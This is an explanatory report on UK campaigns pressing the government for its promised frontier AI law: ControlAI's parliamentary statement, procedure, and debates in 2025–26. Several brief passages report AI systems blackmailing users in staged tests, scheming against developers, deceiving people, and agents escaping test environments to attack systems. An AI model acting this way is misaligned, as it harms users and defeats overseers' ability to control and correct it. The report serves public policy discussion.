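# Campaigns for the UK's promised frontier AI law

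## What Labour promised and how Parliament can press for a law

Before it won the general election of July 2024, the UK's Labour Party promised a frontier AI law that would place legal duties on the few companies that build the most capable AI models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill. Members of both Houses of Parliament, AI researchers and campaign groups have pressed ministers to keep the promise, and some want much more than Labour offered, up to a ban on AI far beyond human ability.

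### The pledge

In part of one sentence on page 35 of its 2024 election manifesto, *Change*, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", to make AI safe to develop and use. In the same sentence, Labour promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and ministers count that part as done. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, took credit for a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Labour put the sentence under the heading "Driving innovation", next to a plan for a new office to help regulators approve products faster.

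The key word in the manifesto is "binding", because until then the companies' safety promises had been voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* recalled that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that Labour would legally require AI companies to share test data. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* described much the same plan, in which Labour would keep the voluntary codes, give them legal force and make frontier developers release their safety data. The manifesto included none of that detail, so either a short act that turned existing promises into legal duties or a full licensing system would arguably satisfy its wording.

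Labour also did not say which companies it meant, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), published the day the manifesto came out. The likely candidates include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and few of them are British. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that a few companies in the United States and China do most advanced AI development. Such a law would therefore apply mainly to foreign firms. It would not cover the much larger number of businesses that only use AI, so it would be far narrower than the European Union's AI Act.

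Courts will not enforce a manifesto, but it carries some weight in Parliament. By a convention that dates from 1945, the unelected House of Lords does not vote down the principle of a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. It is also hard to accuse a Labour MP of disloyalty for asking for something in the party's manifesto.

The first sign of delay came in the King's Speech of July 2024, within a fortnight of the election. The monarch reads the speech, but the government writes it to set out its laws for the coming session, as Freshfields' *King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains. In the 2024 speech, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and BusinessCloud reported that they listed no AI bill. Later that month Kyle promised to consult on proposals "shortly", but no consultation followed, and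 the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney criticised the government for this in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). The speech that opened the 2026–27 session, on 13 May 2026, did not mention AI, and the briefing published with it, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), listed no AI bill. The closest measure in the briefing was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers relax existing rules so that companies could try out new technologies, including AI.

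### Frontier AI, superintelligence and the fear of losing control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unlike ordinary software, one such model can serve many purposes. A House of Commons committee judged in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that these models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". A model at the frontier this year will be unremarkable in two years, so a law needs either a definition that changes with the technology or a provision giving someone the power to update it.

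Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and campaigners, bills and ministers use the word in different senses. Narayan spoke in October 2026 of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" without defining it, but a bill that makes superintelligence a crime has to define it.

Much of the campaigning rests on the risk of losing control of AI, meaning that a system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Misuse, where a person uses an obedient model to do harm, is a separate concern. Ministers have accepted loss of control as a real possibility, and Kyle said that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". The evidence so far consists of small episodes and laboratory tests, none of which amounts to a loss of control on the scale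 that campaigners fear. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found that most of the AI models it tested would blackmail a human user in a staged scenario. The Commons committee pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Specialists worry that nobody can yet show that the safeguards will hold as models improve. The government's testing body has said that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

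That body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It employs more than a hundred technical experts, who test the leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release. By Cavanaugh and Singer's account, it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. But companies give AISI this access voluntarily. It has no legal power to demand a model or to stop a release because of what it finds. Nearly every campaign therefore calls for a "statutory footing" for AISI, which means an act of Parliament that establishes the institute and sets out its powers. Parliament could write AISI into law and still leave testing voluntary, so the effect of any proposal depends on which powers it would give the institute.

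### The ministers responsible

Under Keir Starmer, prime minister from July 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for the promised bill. Kyle ran the department until September 2025, when Liz Kendall succeeded him. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and neither minister who had led on the bill stayed in government. Kendall left the same day, as Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, and Burnham sacked Kyle, who was by then business secretary.

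Burnham also abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, took over responsibility for AI strategy and AISI. The business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, took on science and innovation, and the culture department took on online safety. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a new AI Taskforce, which sits beside the prime minister's office and is chaired by the former science minister Lord Vallance.

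Narayan, until then a junior minister in DSIT, was promoted and kept the AI brief. He attends cabinet but does not rank as a full cabinet minister, a distinction that Ball (2026) drew in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Stanciuc (2026) slightly overstated the job by describing it as a cabinet seat in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*.

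| | Under Keir Starmer (July 2024 to July 2026) | Under Andy Burnham (from 20 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology secretary | Peter Kyle, then Liz Kendall from September 2025 | None: post abolished with DSIT |
| AI minister | Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in DSIT from September 2025 | Narayan, in the Cabinet Office, attending cabinet |
| Department in charge of AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |

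Ball thought AI policy was the most fragmented part of the new arrangement, and doubted that Narayan would oversee much of it from day to day. Campaigners for a law no longer had one secretary of state who was clearly responsible for bringing in the bill, but AISI and the AI strategy were now much closer to the prime minister, who can settle the matter if he chooses.

### How a bill becomes law, and what backbenchers can do

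Ministers control most of the House of Commons' time. Its standing orders give government business priority at every sitting, except on a fixed number of days. In a session of normal length, the opposition parties get twenty of these days, backbenchers (MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople) get about thirty-five for debates they choose, and backbenchers' bills get thirteen Fridays.

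A bill needs that time repeatedly. First reading is a formality. At second reading MPs debate the principle and vote on it, after which a committee works through the text clause by clause. The bill then returns to the whole House for its report stage and third reading. The Lords go through the same steps, the two Houses settle any differences, and the King gives his assent. A government with a secure majority can do all this in a few months, or in a few days if it considers the matter urgent enough. Without government time a bill usually gets no further than the first step or two. If a bill would add to public spending, as one creating a new regulator probably would, the Commons must also pass a separate resolution to allow it, and only a minister can propose one.

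A frontier AI law therefore depends in practice on ministers wanting it. Backbenchers can press them in several ways, which differ considerably in what they oblige a minister to do.

A signed statement shows how many parliamentarians support a demand. It has no standing in parliamentary procedure, and it does not oblige ministers to act or signatories to vote a particular way. Ministers have to support government policy in public, so the names come from backbenchers, opposition parties and the Lords. If the list is long and includes many Labour names, party managers can see that they may face opposition from within the party. Organisers can also use the list to find people to approach when they need a speech or an amendment.

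The government must answer written questions, normally within about a week in the Commons, and Parliament publishes the answers. Any MP can table many of them with little effort, and they are good for establishing facts and dates. But nobody can force the government to give a useful answer. Olney asked when it would consult on frontier AI and received a general statement about regulation with no date.

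In a debate, a minister has to listen to the case and reply in person, and MPs can interrupt. Backbenchers can apply for time in the main chamber or in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where the House takes no votes. The motion is usually neutral, such as that the House "has considered" a subject, and even a substantive motion rarely binds the government. Campaigners hope to get a statement from the minister that they can quote later.

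An amendment comes closer to making law, because it attaches a proposal to a bill that already has government time. It can change the bill's wording or add a new clause. It has to fall within the subject of the bill, and in the Commons the chair decides which amendments MPs debate and vote on. A government with a large majority will defeat almost anything it dislikes, so many amendments are meant to make a minister explain on the record what is wrong with a specific text. Sometimes the minister then drafts a government version. The government is more likely to lose in the Lords, where it has no majority, and a defeat there sends the question back to the Commons. Ministers can also table amendments themselves. In October 2026 they tabled a new clause on AI companies for their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI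 firms*, so they have taken at least one legislative step on AI despite the lack of a frontier AI bill.

A ten minute rule bill is one of the methods least likely to change the law, but it gives a campaign a speech, publicity and a named bill that it can ask other people to support. On most Tuesdays and Wednesdays, at a busy time of day, one backbencher may speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill, and one opponent may reply at the same length. If the House agrees, the bill has its first reading, for which the MP does not need a finished text. It then joins the queue for a Friday, behind the bills of MPs who won a place in the annual ballot. Time nearly always runs out before MPs reach it, and at the end of the day's sitting a single MP can block it by shouting "object". If the bill has not passed when the session ends, it lapses.

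Select committees work more slowly and usually in more depth. The House of Commons appoints one to examine the spending, administration and policy of each main department, and some other committees draw members from both Houses. They choose their own inquiries, question witnesses and publish recommendations. By convention the government replies within two months, but it can reject every recommendation. Their reports are harder to dismiss than a campaigner's letter, because members of several parties have usually agreed the text and the governing party often has most of the seats. Labour MPs, for example, hold seven of the eleven seats on the business committee. The committee chairs also sit together as the Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister. Appearing before it on 30 November 2026, Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.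 His office published the remarks as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

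## The ControlAI statement signed by more than 125 parliamentarians

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, has collected more parliamentarians' signatures in support of the promised frontier AI bill than any other campaign. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed its three-paragraph statement. The group wants a ban on superintelligence but left this out of the statement.

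### ControlAI and its plan

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), Miotti wrote that the group had fewer than fifteen staff and exists to avert human extinction, which in Miotti's view means preventing superintelligence altogether. ControlAI began by working with British politicians and now does similar work in the United States, Canada and Germany.

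*The Direct Institutional Plan* describes ControlAI's method of the same name. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that would lead to it. They then brief everyone with a part in the democratic process, including MPs, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI invites other groups and private citizens to do the same without waiting for its permission.

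ControlAI wants four measures in national law:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a ban on certain dangerous abilities, such as hacking and the automation of AI research
- a duty on companies to show, before they run a model, that it will not use forbidden abilities
- a licensing system for advanced AI development

It hopes that countries with such laws will then agree a treaty with inspections and sanctions like those governments use against the spread of nuclear weapons.

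Most of the people ControlAI has briefed in Britain are backbenchers and peers, who cannot pass legislation by themselves. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, explains the briefings by arguing that politicians will not deal with a problem until it is common knowledge among them. When a politician takes a public position, colleagues see that somebody they know takes the issue seriously.

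### What signatories agree to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is 77 words long. It opens by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company bosses who have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The quotation comes from a one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

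Read strictly, this paragraph reports what other people have said, and it is true whatever the signatory believes. ControlAI reads more into it and describes its supporters as lawmakers who recognise the risk of extinction. The appeal to experts is deliberate. Leticia García Martínez (2025) noted in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a campaigner who simply asserts that AI could wipe out humanity will have to prove it on the spot, and lacks the standing to do so. A politician who sees the list of names is more willing to hear the argument.

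In the middle paragraph, the signatories give their own view that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, helps growth and public services, and that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." An MP who wants the health service to use more AI can sign this comfortably. But the best-known AI models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the ones Labour promised to regulate, and they fit neither description. They are not specialised, since their makers sell them for almost any task, and they are not superintelligent in ControlAI's sense.

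The statement does not define superintelligence, and ControlAI has used at least two definitions elsewhere. In its plan, the word means systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In an interview for *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025), Miotti defined it as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The claim that superintelligence threatens security is true by definition in Miotti's sense, but under the plan's definition it is a prediction that people can reasonably dispute.

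The statement ends with the demand that the UK secure the benefits of AI and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The wording differs slightly from Labour's manifesto, which promised rules for a "handful of companies" rather than for systems. ControlAI also attributes the promise to the UK rather than the Labour Party, so Conservatives and Liberal Democrats can sign without endorsing a Labour manifesto.

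Signatories do not agree to any particular content for the law, and the statement does not mention licences, a statutory footing for AISI, penalties or a date. This fits García Martínez's advice to other campaigners to decide what is essential and be ready to concede the rest. Signatories agree only to let ControlAI publish their name and photograph. Separately, ControlAI has asked members of either House who are willing to do more to introduce a full draft bill, which it wrote with the help of parliamentary lawyers and has taken to the prime minister's office.

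The 125 names are good evidence that parliamentarians support keeping the manifesto promise, but not that they support a ban. García Martínez describes the statement as a way to build a coalition, after which ControlAI could start making the case for prohibition. Some supporters have since backed a ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed the statement, later introduced the superintelligence bill, which ControlAI drafted. Others have asked for different measures. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, wants binding global rules that require tests and off switches for very powerful models.

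### From a cold email to a speech in Parliament

The most detailed account of the recruitment, by lgonza and a co-author, divides it into five steps: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a campaigning group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They took their data from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff, and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this conflict of interest, but the figures are in effect the campaign's own.

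ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then found that writing to members without one worked better than expected. Members who did not reply usually had full inboxes, so García Martínez wrote again, often several times, and reports that nobody was angry. At the end of each meeting, ControlAI's staff asked whether a colleague might also be interested.

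Two people from ControlAI usually gave the briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians in the first round of meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI. Some had used ChatGPT to help with a speech and not much else. An MP also typically has only three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

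In the briefing, ControlAI's staff showed the 2023 declaration and went through the names on it. They explained that engineers train an AI model on large amounts of data rather than writing its abilities line by line as they would for ordinary software, and that even its makers understand little of what goes on inside it. They described an experiment in which Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that leading models could scheme against their developers' instructions. They also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

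They also brought evidence about voters. ControlAI had commissioned the pollster YouGov to question 2,344 adults in January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 87% supported a safety regime for AI development and 74% wanted to give AISI the powers of a regulator. TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* reported that 60% would outlaw developing AI "smarter than human", and that 9% trusted technology bosses to act in the public interest when they discuss regulation. A campaign group paid for the poll, and people readily agree to safety rules when a question mentions no drawbacks, so the results are better evidence of the direction of public opinion than of its strength.

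ControlAI asked politicians to sign after briefing them. lgonza and the co-author count more than 160 meetings up to 5 May 2026, for which about three staff members were responsible. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began, and there must have been many of them. Even if all 160 meetings had been with one such unconverted politician each, that rate would have produced only 78 signatures, more than forty short of the total. García Martínez says supporters had begun to recruit their colleagues, which probably explains part of the gap.

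The share of people who signed after a briefing also rose. In May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, García Martínez reported that one in three of the people ControlAI had met had signed. The average later reached nearly one in two over about 160 meetings, so roughly six in ten of the people it met after that report must have signed, if ControlAI counted the same way throughout. However, those who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic than the rest. Miotti says the group began by writing to every UK lawmaker. There are more than 1,700, counting the devolved legislatures, so about nine in ten had not had a briefing by May 2026.

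Constituents' emails produced far fewer signatures than meetings did. ControlAI has an online tool for writing to an MP, and about a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list are British. These subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails alone brought in five to ten signatories. That is one signatory per 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings. Most of the emails were sent in the second half of 2025 or later, when the list was already long. García Martínez gives the emails somewhat more credit, because MPs who had heard from constituents took more notice of the issue.

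For the fourth step, lgonza and the co-author count 20 public statements about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Even if 20 different people made them, those people would equal fewer than one in six of the signatories. The fifth step had produced two House of Lords debates in January 2026 and the shutdown amendment that Sobel and other MPs tabled in March.

### From 20 names to 125

ControlAI says it began systematic briefings in November 2024. Staff in MPs' offices and some MPs had warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", and García Martínez admits to sometimes believing them. But the group had more than 20 signatures in less than three months, and it considered this first round a successful trial of the plan. It gave its poll to *TIME* in early February 2025, just before an AI summit in Paris.

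The group announced on 11 December 2025 that it had passed 100 supporters, and called them the world's first coalition of lawmakers to recognise the threat from AI. When lgonza and the co-author looked for an earlier coalition in the United States, the European Union, the UK and Canada, they found only one sitting legislator, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 declaration. They accept that they may have missed something elsewhere.

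Former ministers gave the announcement much of its weight. Des Browne, now Lord Browne of Ladyton, had been a Labour defence secretary. Viscount Camrose had been responsible for AI in the last Conservative government, and Zac Goldsmith, now Lord Goldsmith, had been a Conservative environment minister. City AM described Browne and Goldsmith as leaders of the campaign and reported the campaign's claim that superintelligence could be the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. Goldsmith complained that governments were far behind AI companies. The campaign also urged Keir Starmer to resist pressure from the White House, which opposed strict rules. Starmer's government replied that existing rules covered AI.

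According to García Martínez, the first ten names were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to be first, the next thirty or forty came at a steady rate, and the campaign then grew faster as supporters spread the message themselves. The published totals do not show much acceleration. ControlAI gained about seven names a month in its first three months, about eight a month from then until December 2025, and about five a month between December and May. The rising success rate suggests that each signature may have become easier to get, but the staff were by then also working on debates and amendments, which may partly explain why the list did not grow faster.

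*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the figure as "more than 125" at the end of July 2026. By then Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign in public, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had endorsed it. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Berger was astonished at how little attention the news received.

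Berger's aims overlap only partly with the statement. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and "guardrails". The investment is not in the statement. Ahmed described formal recognition as the purpose of the whole campaign, but the signatories asked for binding regulation, which is a firmer demand because a government could formally recognise a threat without placing any new duty on a company.

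### Who signed

Of the 125 signatories in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The 46 or 47 in each House were about 7% of the 650 MPs and about 6% of the roughly 800 members of the Lords. The share of MPs rises to a little over 8% if ministers, up to 95 of whom can sit in the Commons, are excluded. lgonza and the co-author put the share of all parliamentarians at 8.9%, which appears too high. The share is nearer 7% if the total includes the devolved legislatures, as the 125 names do.

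The 32 devolved members cannot vote on a UK bill. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the May count, so some of these members may have lost their seats or retired.

ControlAI's public list has 120 names, including 44 MPs, and does not give their parties. The breakdown below groups the MPs by the party each stood for at the 2024 general election.

| Party | MPs on ControlAI's list | MPs elected in 2024 |
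|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green Party | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

The campaign has cross-party but uneven support. It won over every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024, but very few from the two largest opposition parties. The three Conservative MPs who signed are Sir Desmond Swayne, Bob Blackman and Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary. Many more Conservative peers signed, as did two bishops, several peers with no party, and Lord Butler of Brockwell, a former head of the civil service.

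The 25 Labour names matter most for the promised bill. They are about 6% of the Labour MPs elected in 2024, far too few to threaten the government's majority. They include a former minister, Anneliese Dodds, but also several MPs on the left of the party whom the leadership was used to hearing from. Starmer had temporarily suspended four of them (John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan) from the parliamentary party. Party managers could ignore this list more easily than one full of loyalists.

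### Objections to the campaign

Tallinn's support leaves ControlAI open to the charge that a rich donor is buying influence over policy. Tallinn has funded organisations concerned with human extinction for years, and was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, two companies that a frontier law would probably cover. Miotti, in turn, accuses AI companies of lobbying governments to stall regulation, and their representatives do meet ministers far more often than ControlAI does. That is a fair point about scale, but it does not settle what influence a donor should have. Donors' money explains how a new group could pay people to lobby parliamentarians for sixteen months, though it explains less well why a former defence secretary and a former AI minister agreed with them.

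A more serious problem with the evidence about the campaign is that ControlAI needs donors and so has an interest in looking effective. In their study, lgonza and a co-author rank it among the fastest-growing of nine British campaigns and end by recommending that people give it more money. Anyone can check the signatories' names against the public list, but the number of meetings and the success rate are much harder to check.

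A second complaint is that politicians risk very little by signing. ControlAI's allies disagree, and lgonza and the co-author call the request demanding because few politicians had ever spoken publicly about extinction from AI. It probably was demanding for the first ten or twenty people to sign. By the time a hundred colleagues had signed, an MP risked much less, and for a Labour member the only policy demand in the text was already party policy. lgonza and the co-author concede that sign-ups are not the same as influence on policy, and that some of these politicians might have reached similar views without a briefing. García Martínez's modest defence is that parliamentarians are polite to every visitor, so a public signature is a better sign of real interest than a friendly meeting.

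The word "extinction" draws the most scepticism. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology bosses exaggerate the power of AI to attract investors. García Martínez accepts that the concern is fair, but replies that the warnings also come from people with no such motive. Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and some employees of AI companies were prepared to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. This is a good answer to the suspicion about motives, but it does not show that the experts are right, and researchers still disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

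Others think that slowing AI down is the greater danger. Friedman cites the American investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths. Miotti replies that governments can prohibit superintelligence and leave many harmless specialised systems alone. How much the world would give up under such a ban depends on whether specialised systems can deliver the medical and scientific advances that AI companies expect from general systems, in which they are investing heavily.

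Most signatories knew little about AI and heard one side of a difficult argument for 45 minutes before ControlAI asked them to sign. ControlAI can answer that they often hear the other side. Several told García Martínez that technology firms regularly lobby them about the benefits of AI and that a meeting about the risks made a welcome change. Politicians also sign many things with a similar amount of information. Still, the signatures are better evidence that the signatories worry about AI than that they have compared different kinds of AI law.

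## Debates, written questions and articles that quoted the promise back to ministers

Between September 2025 and July 2026, MPs and peers repeatedly asked ministers what had happened to the promised frontier AI bill. They wrote articles, submitted questions and held five debates on AI. No minister gave a date. In the summer of 2025 ministers said they were still "committed" to AI legislation, but a year later they were explaining why existing regulators should deal with most AI.

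### Asking for a date

In September 2025, days after Liz Kendall became technology secretary, Sarah Olney, the Liberal Democrat MP for Richmond Park, published an article presenting the change of minister as a chance to start again. It quoted Peter Kyle's statement of 26 July 2024 that the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation" so that the country could enjoy the benefits safely. It also quoted a pledge made in the summer of 2025 by Lord Vallance, then the science minister, which is identical to Kyle's as PoliticsHome printed them. After a year in office, ministers had not withdrawn the commitment or added to it.

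Olney had also asked about a consultation date in a written question, without success. The government replied that departments were working with regulators and that good regulation could "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". The part of the reply that Olney quoted does not mention a consultation or frontier AI.

Olney wanted the bill to put AISI on a statutory footing and give it whatever regulatory powers it needed to deal with the most advanced systems. The article cites Kyle in support, but his earlier plan to make the companies' voluntary codes binding would not necessarily have changed AISI's status.

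Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had similar trouble getting an answer. In 2025 a minister told him that the government was "undertaking consultation on legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*. The minister may have meant private conversations, because the government had not published a consultation paper. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025) records that on 17 November Holmes asked when the government would publish one and when it would introduce a bill.

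### The Westminster Hall debate of December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, helped him prepare. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record, he complained that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company. He described tests in which models had deceived people, and asked for a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to AI.

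Anneliese Dodds, the former Labour minister who had signed the ControlAI statement, made the most precise request. She wanted a timeline for the bill, compulsory evaluations of frontier models before release, and a duty on companies to be open about safety. She also disputed the government's view that AI companies were keeping to their international agreements.

Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, quoted the manifesto and accused ministers of delay. Kendall had suggested to a committee that month that there would be no general AI law in this Parliament, and Spencer argued that the uncertainty was deterring investors. He used the pledge as evidence of muddle but did not ask Labour to keep it. He warned against copying the European Union and thought it naive to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI.

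Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, doubted that Parliament could regulate a technology, and compared doing so to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Wrigley thought most of the harms MPs had raised were old ones that AI made quicker and easier, so the law should deal with how people use it. Wrigley's own party spokesperson, Victoria Collins, asked when the AI bill would arrive. Wrigley also said that AI models give unpredictable answers, which makes ordinary software testing unreliable and is a reason for the specialised tests Dodds wanted.

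Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru asked for a worldwide ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that companies could develop it safely, and wanted Britain to call another summit to negotiate the ban. Many of the other speakers were more worried about harms that people already suffer, including fake sexual images, fraud, bias against women, chatbots that give children dangerous advice, and the use of novelists' work without payment. A law confined to frontier developers would help with some of these at best.

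Kanishka Narayan, answering a Westminster Hall debate for the first time, largely sided with Wrigley. Narayan said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated "at the point of use". Under that approach, the law binds the employer, bank or hospital that uses a system, and its existing regulator enforces the rules. Narayan cited equality law as an example, since it forbids discrimination when a computer helps to decide who gets a job. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, interrupted to say that she knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described, and doubted that the present law could deal with it.

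On the bill, Narayan said the government did not speculate about legislation but would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation ahead of bringing forward any legislation". Kyle and Vallance had been committed to a law, but Narayan's wording left open whether there would be one.

### From regulation to prohibition

In the same month, a Labour parliamentarian made the argument to the party's own supporters in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. The writer, a supporter of the ControlAI statement, quoted the manifesto and attributed the delay to "competing priorities". The writer proposed that the promised bill should ban the pursuit of superintelligence and that AISI should become the regulator, monitoring what companies develop and enforcing the ban. Companies could still make specialised AI.

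Olney's request was much narrower than the LabourList proposal, although it also involved legal powers for AISI. Ministers could meet it by letting the institute demand access to models and safety data, and leave Parliament to decide later whether to ban anything. The LabourList proposal would make it an offence to try to build superintelligence, so it needs a definition of superintelligence and a way to find out what a company is trying to build. The manifesto fits Olney's request better, because rules for the companies that develop powerful models seem to imply that they will keep developing them. The LabourList writer did acknowledge that the law might take a different form.

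Two debates in the House of Lords the following month were also mainly about prohibition. Each was a "question for short debate", which ends with a minister's reply and no vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debates, thanked ControlAI for its help.

Fairfax, a Conservative, went first, on 8 January 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, the question was what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" after the head of MI5 warned of systems that might escape human control. Fairfax asked the government to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to promote an international agreement against it. These requests did not include the frontier bill.

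Other speakers brought up the bill (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, hoped Labour would do what its manifesto said. Baroness Cass, who sits with no party, thought the country was at "significant risk" without legislation. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, objected mostly on behalf of businesses, which were supposed to prepare for heavy regulation that never came.

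Some peers had different worries. Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, was sceptical that today's language models would ever lead to human-level intelligence. She was more concerned about public services that depend on AI, because AI needs electricity and data cables, and 45,000 households in Berlin had just lost power. Baroness Kidron, another peer with no party, feared that Britain was coming to rely on a few American suppliers whose systems it could neither inspect nor give up. But she joined Fairfax in asking for a stronger AISI.

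Replying for the government, Lord Leong repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave a "free pass" to the developers of general AI. Leong answered that AI has many layers, from data centres to models, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate. A few minutes later he said that, in his personal opinion, it would be very difficult to have "one AI regulation Bill to cover everything". The bill Labour had promised, however, was to cover a handful of companies, and Leong did not explain why it was delayed.

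On 29 January, Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second debate by asking whether the government had plans for an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Hunt had raised the same dangers in an oral question three days earlier. Hunt argued that each company feels forced to go faster because its competitors do, so no single company can be expected to stop. Hunt replied to those who thought a treaty unrealistic that governments had agreed to cut nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

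Hunt also repeated an argument that Baroness Harding, a Conservative, had made to the House earlier that month. She wanted a commission for AI similar to the 1980s committee on embryo research chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. That committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos after 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Britain had therefore settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and the limit lasted for decades.

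Even peers who took the danger seriously disagreed about a moratorium, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The Bishop of Hereford called it the only safe way forward. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She preferred that Britain act alone by requiring researchers to tell the government what they were working on. Lord Tarassenko, who sits with no party, considered a moratorium unenforceable. He asked instead for a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, including whether to put AISI on a statutory footing and compel companies to open their models to testing. His request was close to what Olney had asked for and what Kyle had once proposed.

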